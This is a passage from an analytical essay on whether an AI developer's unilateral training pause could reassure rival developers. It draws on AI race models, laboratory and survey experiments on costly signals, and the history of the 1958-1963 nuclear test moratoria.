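Osgood's rules and tit-for-tat assume that the players will keep interacting, but a technology race may end with one of them winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

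If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity between the teams (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With complete enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of a safe outcome, and the leader needs a lead of 1 to be fully safe.

A lead therefore allows a developer to be more cautious. But a developer that intends to keep racing can also pause for a few weeks without losing first place if its lead is large. A rival that sees the pause may reasonably conclude that the developer is far ahead, and learn little about whether it is cooperative.

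Knowing who is ahead can also make a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, complete enmity and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that competitors compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. A pause could therefore speed rivals up if it shows that the developer is only slightly ahead.

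The closest model of this problem is in Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the model, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish it so that others can prepare defences. If it publishes, its rival learns that the danger is real, which is a reason for caution, but also that the laboratory is probably far along, which is a reason to catch up.

Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory that publishes a warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory with evidence published, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories publish less often because they have more to lose from being chased, so a warning is weaker evidence of progress than it first appears. If an advanced laboratory loses 2 from being chased, a less advanced one loses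 1, and publishing is worth 1 before expenses, Ding's formula implies that the rival speeds up after a quarter of all warnings.

Developers seem to react to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

A pause announced because of something alarming in a new model would carry the same news and also slow the sender down, making catching up both more attractive and easier. Ding notes that if the lead is insurmountable, news of progress discourages the rival instead. But a long enough pause could make such a lead contestable. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states competing over a risky technology, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that paused for too long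 might let the laggard catch up and use it.

### Power shifts and type shifts

Even a rival that believes the developer is sincere today may doubt that it will remain sincere. Patell and Guest divide this doubt into two problems. In a *power shift*, the sender later becomes so powerful that its present sacrifices and conduct are a poor guide to what it will do. A deposit that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. In a *type shift*, the sender's intentions change after it has sent the signal, perhaps because new leaders take over or the existing ones find that dominance is within reach.

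Their paper concerns states and a decisive advantage. An adversary that doubts the signal can start a preventive war. If the adversary would lose 10 from war and 100 from later domination, it refrains from attacking only if the chance that the sender later changes type is at most 10%, even if it is certain that the sender is restrained today.

I expect both problems to be milder between companies, at least for now. In the earlier example, a rival gained 4 from mutual restraint and lost 6 if the other developer exploited it. If the rival is sure that the developer is a cooperator now, it can accept up to a 40% chance that this will change. A company that wins a large market is still subject to courts and regulators and still needs employees and customers, so its rivals keep some means of punishing it. A six-week pause also leaves less time for the developer's intentions to change than the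 years a state might need to build a decisive advantage.

The risk of a type shift matters more as the prize grows. If the rival would lose 36 instead of 6 by being exploited, perhaps because AI was about to speed up its own development and make the lead permanent, the acceptable chance of a type shift would fall from 40% to 10%. This is a particular problem for restraint in small steps, because several early pauses that sacrifice little are weak evidence of how a developer would behave near the end of a race. Later pauses should count for more, because more is at stake and because they show that the developer's intentions haven't changed yet.

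The problem of states also arises when the companies are in different countries. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese developer might trust Anthropic's managers and still worry about what the American government would do with Anthropic's models.

### How much trust it takes to stop first

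Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask when one firm's decision to stop will lead the other to stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology that may cause a disaster, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If both are known to be rational and can see each other stop immediately, neither continues past that point.

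Fudenberg and Koh then also assume that news of a stop arrives late and that each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops. In one numerical example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the race continues, while news of a stop takes two units to arrive. Their formulas give the following results.

| Trust that the rival is not a type that never stops | What happens |
|---|---|
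| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop together, but neither will stop first |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing |

The thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example. Stopping alone requires about twice as much trust as stopping together. When trust falls between the two thresholds, a developer would do better to propose a date for both to stop than to pause alone.

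Faster news brings a rival's answer sooner, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for the other side to stop first. If trust is about 8%, the firms can coordinate on stopping together as long as news takes more than about 2.3 units of time. With shorter delays they cannot, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56. Better monitoring could therefore make matters worse before it made them better.

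Stops in this model are permanent, whereas a training pause is temporary, so the model's trust thresholds don't apply directly to a six-week pause. Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might support earlier restraint, but it might also keep firms racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

### More than two rivals

Suppose A pauses and hopes that B and C will both hold back too. B has the same payoffs as the rival in the earlier example, and loses 6 if it holds back while either A or C races. B will therefore hold back only if it is more than 60% confident that both A and C will do the same.

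A's pause convinces B that A is 90% likely to hold back. If they were the only two developers, that would be more than enough for B to hold back too. But if B thinks there is only a 50% chance that C will hold back, the chance that both A and C will is 45%, and B races. Even if B were certain that A would hold back, the chance would rise only to 50%. A then sees B racing and may conclude that B had always intended to race, although B would have held back if C hadn't existed. Because of that mistake, A resumes training too.

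Adding rivals also raises the risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If no team knows any capabilities, and both *μ* and *e* are 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. (When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.)

Fudenberg and Koh argue that under perfect monitoring their result extends to any number of rational firms, so having many rivals need not by itself prevent restraint. The last firm still racing would prefer to stop, so the second-last can stop, knowing the last will follow, and so on back to the first. This reasoning fails if one firm never stops.

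B's choice also depends on how far behind the uncooperative developer is. Suppose C is a year behind, so that B still gains 2 by holding back with A while C races. If A is 90% likely to hold back, B's expected payoff from holding back is at least 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2, so B should hold back whatever C does. But C gets closer every week the others pause. If Amodei is right that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, the American companies could pause together for at most that long before losing their whole lead.

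A and B could also offer C an incentive to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small.

### When a racer would want to stop anyway

So far, "racer" has meant a developer that wants to continue whatever its rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely self-interested state could want a moratorium on superintelligence, because losing control of it would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, contrasts superintelligence with a missile, which mainly harms its target.

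In the model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does there is a 15% chance that it loses control. Let *C* be the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the formulas give these results:

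- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Reassurance is useful only in the middle range. Below it, a state would race even against a rival that was certain to pause, and above it neither state needs reassurance. But a pause could also help as a warning. If it led a rival to raise its estimate of *C* from 1 to 3, the rival would go from wanting to race regardless to wanting to match a pause, even if its opinion of the developer that paused hadn't improved.

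The results are less encouraging if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause, but the laggard does best to race, however sincere the leader's pause is. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

The case for a self-interested moratorium depends on states believing that the harm from losing control of AI would be several times greater than the benefit of winning the race safely. The case is stronger if coming second isn't so bad. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that counts only its own progress overestimates what it will gain by racing.

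Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. These show growing concern, but don't establish that any government has reached the threshold. The model also assumes that both states know *C* and agree on it, that they choose only once, and that no other states are involved. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. If a third state raced regardless, the other two could pause and still suffer the disaster they were trying to avoid.

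## Experiments and statistical studies of conciliatory gestures

In the models, a rival that sees a gesture works out what it reveals and acts accordingly, but real people may not. Psychologists began testing this in the 1960s with simple games, and political scientists later added survey experiments and statistical studies of relations between states. The studies below give some idea of how people read restraint from someone they have reason to distrust, though they are not about AI developers.

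### GRIT in the laboratory

Osgood's proposal was easy to test because it consists of definite steps. In *Inducing Trust* (1968), Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that resembled disarmament. Players could convert missiles into factories, which benefited both players if both did it but left a player exposed if the other kept its missiles. Some students unknowingly faced a programmed opponent. One program matched the student's number of missiles, and another kept slightly fewer. Some opponents announced their intentions honestly before moving.

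Students cooperated more with both programs than with each other. The conciliatory program did best when accompanied by honest announcements, but its advantage over simple copying was small.

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University who ran many of the later experiments, reviewed the field in *Trust Development, the GRIT Proposal, and the Effects of Conciliatory Acts on Conflict and Cooperation* (1978) and concluded that the laboratory evidence supported most of Osgood's steps. Players cooperated more when the other side announced that it meant to cooperate, and they came to trust opponents who repeatedly did what they had announced. In another 1978 paper, Lindskold and Collins found that a GRIT strategy drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat from both groups and individuals. The group result is more relevant here because companies make decisions about training in groups.

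A player can announce a cooperative move without intending to make it, so the models imply that announcements should have little effect. They probably helped in these games because the next move confirmed them within seconds. A player who sees an unexplained cooperative move may take it for a mistake or a trap, but one who heard about it beforehand can check whether the other side keeps its word. Rivals can check a developer's announced six-week pause in the same way only if they can see whether training has stopped.

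The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In one experiment, a simulated opponent answered the subjects' penalties with equal penalties, with fixed ones of five or 20 points, or with none. It then began sending honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had met equal retaliation were more cooperative at first than those who had met the fixed penalties, but the difference soon faded, probably because the opponent no longer punished anyone who exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. So a record of toughness seems to add little to the protection a conciliatory player gets from being ready to respond now.

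These experiments test GRIT under easier conditions than an AI company would face. A programmed opponent never abandons the strategy under pressure, and it can make dozens of conciliatory moves in an hour. A company that pauses for weeks at a time might make only two or three moves a year, with investors and staff asking each time why no rival has reciprocated.

### Whether cooperators find each other

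In the usual GRIT experiment, both players had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so neither had a hidden type for the other to discover. Yoder and Haynes added hidden types by running Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in sessions of 24 to 43 games. For each game, a computer paired two players and made each either a conditional cooperator or a racer. In the second round, a cooperator earned $1 if both sides cooperated and 67 cents if it exploited the other side, while a racer earned 67 cents if both cooperated and $1 if it exploited the other side. Either type earned 33 cents if both raced and nothing if the other side exploited it.

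Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was a cooperator (one third, one half or two thirds). First-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type (earning 50 cents if correct) and said how confident they were, so the experiment measured beliefs separately from behaviour.

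Racers often imitated cooperators when the stakes in the first round were low, and much less often when they were high. Cooperators made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were cooperators, a cooperative move had a likelihood ratio of less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and about 5.5 at the highest. The rival in the earlier example, who started at 30% confidence and needed a ratio of 3.5, should ignore a cooperative move at the lowest stakes and believe one at the highest. The players' own trust also rose more after a cooperative move at higher stakes.

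But cooperators were also reluctant to make the expensive move, so pairs of cooperators did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted. Even there, the share of these pairs who cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40% with all levels of trust combined, and at 54% with the highest initial trust. The theory predicted 100% in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. When the chance of meeting a cooperator was only one third, pairs of cooperators failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

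Pessimism accounts for part of the shortfall. Yoder and Haynes looked at cases where a cooperator would have done better to cooperate in the first round, given how people in the experiment actually behaved. Cooperators raced in 43% of these cases, which in one condition lowered their expected earnings from 91 cents to 65 cents. Those who raced were also worse at judging others. After seeing a partner cooperate, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Practice made no noticeable difference.

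Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a response the situation forces on everyone. If they are right, the same pause could succeed or fail depending on who runs the rival company.

Both players in the experiment moved at the same time, so it tests a joint first step better than a unilateral pause. A unilateral pause might separate the types less well than the laboratory figures suggest.

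### What senders pay and what receivers infer

A signal can fail because people who don't mean it send it anyway, or because receivers don't believe it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested these two possibilities separately in experiments on threats, run online and in a laboratory at MIT. Quek randomly assigned senders high or low resolve and let them pay to back up a threat. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, which is consistent with costly-signaling theory. But receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. Threats without payment deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

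The cost of signalling in those games was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, though in theory high enough that only resolved senders would pay it. Quek therefore varied the cost in the later study of all four signalling mechanisms. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country threatening war over territory. Each saw one mechanism and one cost, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

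| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost (2 out of 10) | High cost (10 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a low cost was no better than none. Scores fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest the sender was unwilling to send a stronger one. The respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could see how much the sender had held back. A rival may be similarly unimpressed when a developer delays one stage for six weeks, if it knows the developer could have stopped all frontier training for six months.

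Installment costs, which are most of what a developer takes on when it announces a pause, were the least persuasive. Even at the highest level, they didn't make a threat significantly more credible than one that cost nothing. Reducible costs increased credibility at both levels, which lends some support to Patell and Guest's interest in deposits that a sender forfeits by breaking its word.

This table supports only a tentative ranking of the mechanisms. Free threats should be equally credible whichever mechanism they nominally belong to, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap must come mostly from the wording, and it is larger than the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. All of the signals were threats, and people may well judge a costly promise of restraint differently.

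Other experiments have examined what a voluntary payment reveals about the payer. Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki (2023) ran four studies with 1,440 Americans, using a public goods game, in which members of a group choose how much to contribute to a common pot. Choosing to pay for a signal helped identify cooperative people, but cheap signals did this better than expensive ones. LEVYNA, Lang's research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, then ran three experiments with more than 2,200 people on the effect of time pressure. When participants had to hurry, expensive signals separated cooperators from selfish players more clearly, but didn't consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had time to think, cooperators tended to choose cheap signals, which more reliably predicted what they did next.

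Companies usually have time to think before they pause, so if their managers behave like these participants, a modest pause could be better evidence of cooperative intent than a drastic one. However, modest costs did not make a threat more credible to Quek's respondents unless the sender could recover those costs by carrying out the threat. Receivers may also give too much credit for large costs. In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), senders made promises that took varying amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although the senders of those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say that such promises were more likely to be honest.

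### Who is reading the signal

In the studies so far, the receivers were strangers with no opinion of the sender, but rival developers often have strong opinions of each other. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied how such opinions affect the reading of a costly concession, using two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The concession increased trust mainly among people who had needed the least reassurance to begin with. Hawks, who tend to favour force in foreign policy and to suspect adversaries, changed their views much less, so the concession pushed opinions further apart.

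Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that suits their views and find fault with the rest. But a similar pattern can arise among people who reason correctly from different assumptions. Suppose two managers at a rival company both expect 90% of cooperators to pause. Before the pause, one is 50% confident that the developer is a cooperator and thinks 20% of racers would pause. The other is only 20% confident and thinks 80% of racers would pause, because a pause is good publicity. If both update by Bayes' rule after the pause, the first manager's confidence rises from 50% to 82% and the second's from 20% to 22%. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 60.

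The same seems to be true of people in power. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) gave a survey experiment to members of Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible to them, as they did to the public. The politicians' judgments of credibility depended more on their foreign policy outlook than on their military or political experience. A developer planning a pause would therefore want to know who decides about training at a rival company and what those people already think of the developer.

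A record of past restraint may help persuade sceptics. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat works only if the target also believes it will be left alone once it complies. Power makes the threat more credible but this assurance less credible, because a stronger country can more easily make further demands. They suggest that the United States often fails to coerce weaker states for this reason.

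An experiment in March 2018 tested the argument on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants imagined advising the American government in 2025, when China demands recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. All read that China had divided another island chain with Vietnam in 2020, but some were told that China had kept to that agreement for five years and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

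The record of restraint raised the credibility of China's assurances by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, while military superiority lowered it by 0.18. The record had no detectable effect on whether respondents believed China's threats, so China could look restrained without looking weak. The record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. These effects were modest, and the record explained only about 2% of the variation in how credible respondents found the assurances, though it consisted of a single episode with a third country.

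Cebul and colleagues found no sign that power and reputation interacted, so a good record helped a strong China about as much as a weak one. In AI, this would mean that a leading developer has more difficulty reassuring others, but can partly offset this by keeping earlier promises. On this evidence, completing one pause should help make the next believable, even if nobody responds to the first. A developer that ended a pause early would damage its record, as China did in the study by renewing pressure on Vietnam.

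### Event data

Political scientists use event data to study whether governments answer each other's gestures over the years, which experiments can't show. Coders read news reports and record each act's source, target and type, and researchers then score each type of action on a scale. On a widely used scale that Joshua Goldstein published in 1992, a military attack scores −10, a denunciation −3.4, a substantive agreement +6.5 and military aid +8.3. Researchers add up the scores by week or month to track how each country treats the other. If one government denounced another and signed a substantive agreement with it in the same week, its score for that week would be +3.1.

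Goldstein and John Freeman used data of this kind in *Three-Way Street* (1990) to study the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the other two. In a simplified form, the equation for the United States is

*A*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *A*(*t* − 1) + *c* × *S*(*t* − 1) + *d* × *C*(*t* − 1) + error,

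where *A* is American behaviour towards the Soviet Union, *S* is Soviet behaviour towards the United States, and *C* is China's behaviour towards one of them. If *b* is large, American policy has a lot of inertia. If *c* is positive, the United States tends to answer the Soviet Union in kind, and if *d* differs from zero, it also reacts to China.

Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the three powers, along with considerable inertia and some indirect reactions involving the third country. Their simulations suggested that a government was more likely to improve relations by sustaining its cooperative initiatives than by making a single gesture and waiting.

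An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2. If the Soviet Union is friendlier by one point for a single week, the United States is friendlier by 0.2 the next week, 0.1 the week after, and so on until the effect disappears. If the Soviet Union stays friendlier by one point, the American response grows each week towards 0.4. A developer that pauses once and then resumes resembles the Soviet Union in the first case, and its rivals may have returned to normal before anyone notices that they responded.

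Reciprocity in this sense, a positive *c*, means only that friendly acts tend to follow friendly acts and hostile acts tend to follow hostile ones, so a long exchange of insults would also produce it. It doesn't prove that one side was answering the other, because both may have been reacting to the same event. The method also needs hundreds of observations, and frontier developers have paused only a handful of times.

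### From the laboratory to a training pause

Participants in Yoder and Haynes's experiment could win about a dollar in a round, and Quek's survey respondents had nothing at stake in the imaginary war. Such low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may take risks with a dollar that they would never take with a company, in which case the results would overstate how readily rivals cooperate. But people may also put less effort into working out what a signal means when little is at stake, and the results would then understate how much rivals believe each other's signals.

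Students and survey respondents might also differ from chief executives. Yoder and Haynes argue that experienced decision-makers are probably at least as rational as undergraduates, so the direction of the effects should carry over. They are less sure that the low rates of cooperation would, because more careful players might cooperate more. Quek's survey results are harder to apply to executives, because the respondents were judging two unnamed countries and had no interests of their own to protect.

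Laboratory experiments also isolate types of signal that are usually mixed in practice. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. A training pause likewise combines sunk costs, future costs and perhaps some damage to the developer's reputation if the developer resumes early, so it doesn't correspond to any single row of Quek's table.

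The most important difference may be that players in these games could see exactly what the other side had done. Suppose that 55% of cooperators and 10% of racers would pause. The likelihood ratio is then 5.5, about the same as for the most expensive first move in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. If a developer that is still training has a 20% chance of being mistaken for one that has stopped, 64% of cooperators and 28% of racers would appear to have paused, and the ratio would fall to about 2.3. That is too low to persuade the rival who needed 3.5, even though the developers' behavior has not changed.

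## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 1996

Pauses in nuclear testing are probably the closest historical parallel to a training pause. A nuclear test, like a frontier training run, is an expensive step towards the next generation of a dangerous technology. A government that stops testing slows its own progress without giving up the weapons it already has. Between 1958 and 1996, several governments announced a moratorium, or temporary halt, before any treaty required one. Historians can now read some of what rival governments said privately about these halts.

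Rivals could check a halt to atmospheric tests more easily than a halt to underground ones. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, which other countries can collect thousands of kilometres away. They detect an underground explosion mainly from its seismic waves, and a small explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake.

### The Soviet halt of March 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop all nuclear tests. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called on the United States and Britain to do the same. If they refused, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test again, according to *End of Nuclear Tests*, a newspaper report of his message on Papers Past.

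Because of its timing, this gesture required little sacrifice. The Soviet Union had completed its largest test series to that point only days earlier, according to an American history in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Laboratories that have just tested new designs need time to study the results and build the next ones, so they lose little by stopping then.

In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Eisenhower called it "peculiar" that the Soviet Union should finish a test series "of unprecedented intensity" and then promise in headlines to stop. He also objected that Khrushchev reserved the right to resume testing if the United States went ahead with a Pacific series that it had announced long before and was about to begin. Khrushchev could therefore expect the United States to refuse to cancel the series, which would free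 him from his promise and let him blame the Americans.

Eisenhower's government had just considered a similar move. In March, hearing that a Soviet announcement was likely, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested that the president declare the coming Pacific series the last of his term. This would have committed the United States to about two years without tests. According to the *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Dulles said the announcement "would be quite dramatic and would not cost much". His draft statement said the president saw no early need for further tests after that summer's.

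The plan failed at a meeting with Eisenhower's military and atomic energy advisers, which Dulles described in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, strongly opposed it, as did the deputy defence secretary and General Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Twining suggested that allies might think the Americans had become frightened. Dulles had recommended the gesture partly because the United States would give up little by making it, and he could easily have imagined that Khrushchev had reasoned the same way.

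### How the West came to join

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Soviet announcement put Washington under great political pressure at a time when people in many countries feared radioactive fallout. Eisenhower didn't stop testing, but he proposed that technical experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban, and Khrushchev agreed.

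The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Meanwhile, the United States carried out its Pacific series of 35 tests between late April and mid-August.

On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) proposed negotiations from 31 October and promised to suspend American tests for a year from that date, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He offered to extend the pause one year at a time if inspections were working and other arms control talks were making progress.

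It is hard to say how much of this the Soviet halt caused. Eisenhower had been interested in a moratorium since at least 1954, when he told advisers that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot". His science advisers had also begun arguing in 1958 that a ban could be verified. In June, according to ICAAD's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958), Dulles wanted to stay free to agree to a suspension after the Pacific series. By early summer, therefore, the United States was already quite likely to pause in the autumn. But Dulles had first proposed a pause because he expected a Soviet announcement, so the Soviet gesture probably brought the decision forward and made it harder to avoid.

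### Last-minute tests

All three countries used the remaining weeks to test. The United States conducted 37 more tests in Nevada, some of them safety experiments, and Britain completed a series in the Pacific. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, ending a unilateral halt of about six months.

At least one Soviet weapons designer had argued against resuming tests. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb, proposed waiting at least a year from Khrushchev's announcement. In that time, designers could rely more on computers and modify the new weapons so that the military could adopt them without tests. Sakharov recalls, in the memoir pages in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023), that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the bomb programme, took these proposals to Khrushchev, who rejected them. The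 leadership evidently did not want to adopt them while the West was still testing.

In autumn 1958, Time reported that the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations had said his country would continue testing until it roughly matched the American and British total for the year. It fell far short, with 34 tests against 77 American and five British, according to official lists.

The talks opened on 31 October, and the Western powers stopped testing. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) said that these tests relieved the United States of its obligation, but that it would keep to the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union held no further tests that year. If the United States had followed strict tit-for-tat, the moratorium would have collapsed in its first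 week. Eisenhower could be patient because the United States had just held more than 70 tests in six months, although he said that it had stopped before finishing its latest series.

### How the joint pause weakened

The moratorium lasted almost three years without an agreement on inspection. American scientists had few underground explosions to learn from. New data seemed to show that the Geneva experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake, although Burr and Montford note that this conclusion later proved mistaken. Critics of the moratorium worked out elaborate ways the Soviet Union might cheat.

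In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pause to the end of the year. The Soviet Union replied that it would not resume testing until another country did. As *Time* pointed out, the Americans then had to either take the blame for resuming first or leave the suspension in place. On 29 December, Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to resume testing. He promised only to give notice before doing so, and said that weapons research would continue in the laboratories.

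The United States didn't test for another 20 months, but the Soviet Union no longer had an American promise to rely on. A rival in that position has to judge the other side's restraint day by day and has good reason to prepare for it to end.

France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and had held three more tests by the end of April 1961. It had not promised to stop testing and took no part in the Geneva talks. But it belonged to NATO, so the Soviet Union could complain that the Western alliance was still testing, although the United States and Britain had no power to stop France. Two developers that paused together would face a similar difficulty if a third, based in the same country as one of them, kept training models.

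### How long the Soviet Union had prepared to resume

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere two days later. The evidence suggests that it had prepared for a long time but decided to resume fairly late. Many Americans believed that it had planned to resume long before, while pretending to negotiate.

| When | What the Soviet Union did |
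|---|---|
| November 1958 to August 1961 | Built a new range in the Arctic for very large explosions |
| For "many months" before September 1961 | Prepared test sites in case it decided to resume |
| 10 July 1961 | Khrushchev told leading scientists that tests would resume |
| 30 August 1961 | Announced the resumption |
| 1 September 1961 | Held the first test |

The Soviet Union built its new test range on the islands of Novaya Zemlya during the moratorium, according to *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), which drew on Russian books and papers published after the Cold War. The country held 24 atmospheric tests on the islands in both 1958 and the autumn of 1961, but with the new range their total yield rose from about 16 to 86 megatons. The second series included the largest bomb ever exploded, at 50 megatons by the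 official figure and 58 by early Russian figures.

American intelligence dated the Soviet decision to resume testing to late July in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), but it was probably made a few weeks earlier. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes a Kremlin meeting that July at which Khrushchev announced the resumption and only Sakharov openly objected. A memoir extract, Time's *Sakharov*, dates this confrontation to 10 July, 53 days before the first explosion.

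This evidence doesn't prove that Khrushchev never meant to keep to the moratorium, since a government that expected its rival to break a pause would also want its test sites ready. The intelligence estimate suggested that in early 1961 Soviet leaders expected the Americans to resume testing first and take the blame. They had some reason to expect this, because the Pentagon was pressing for tests and President Kennedy was already studying whether to resume them when the Soviet Union did.

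The Soviet Union, however, was better prepared to resume testing. It could start a huge atmospheric series within days of announcing it, while the United States began testing underground on 15 September but needed until April 1962 to return to the atmosphere. An AI developer could also keep its chips and staff ready during a pause. Osgood's rules require it to be able to retaliate, but its rivals can't tell whether it is ready to retaliate or ready to resume first.

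Military and political motives both seem to have contributed to the decision to resume testing. According to the intelligence estimate, work on missile defences was the most urgent technical reason for testing, and firm Western resistance over Berlin almost certainly had a major influence on the timing. On 6 September Khrushchev told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that both sides had mobilised. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he also admitted that the tests had made Kennedy's position harder, because anyone who now favoured peace would look intimidated. In another conversation with Nehru, he defended resumption by arguing that countries unwilling to disarm should accept parity in the number of explosions.

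By Burr and Montford's count, the two sides then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The American estimate of September 1961 still left open whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the nearly three-year moratorium, because nobody had been able to check.

### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy unilaterally pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. He also called for better relations and a test-ban treaty.

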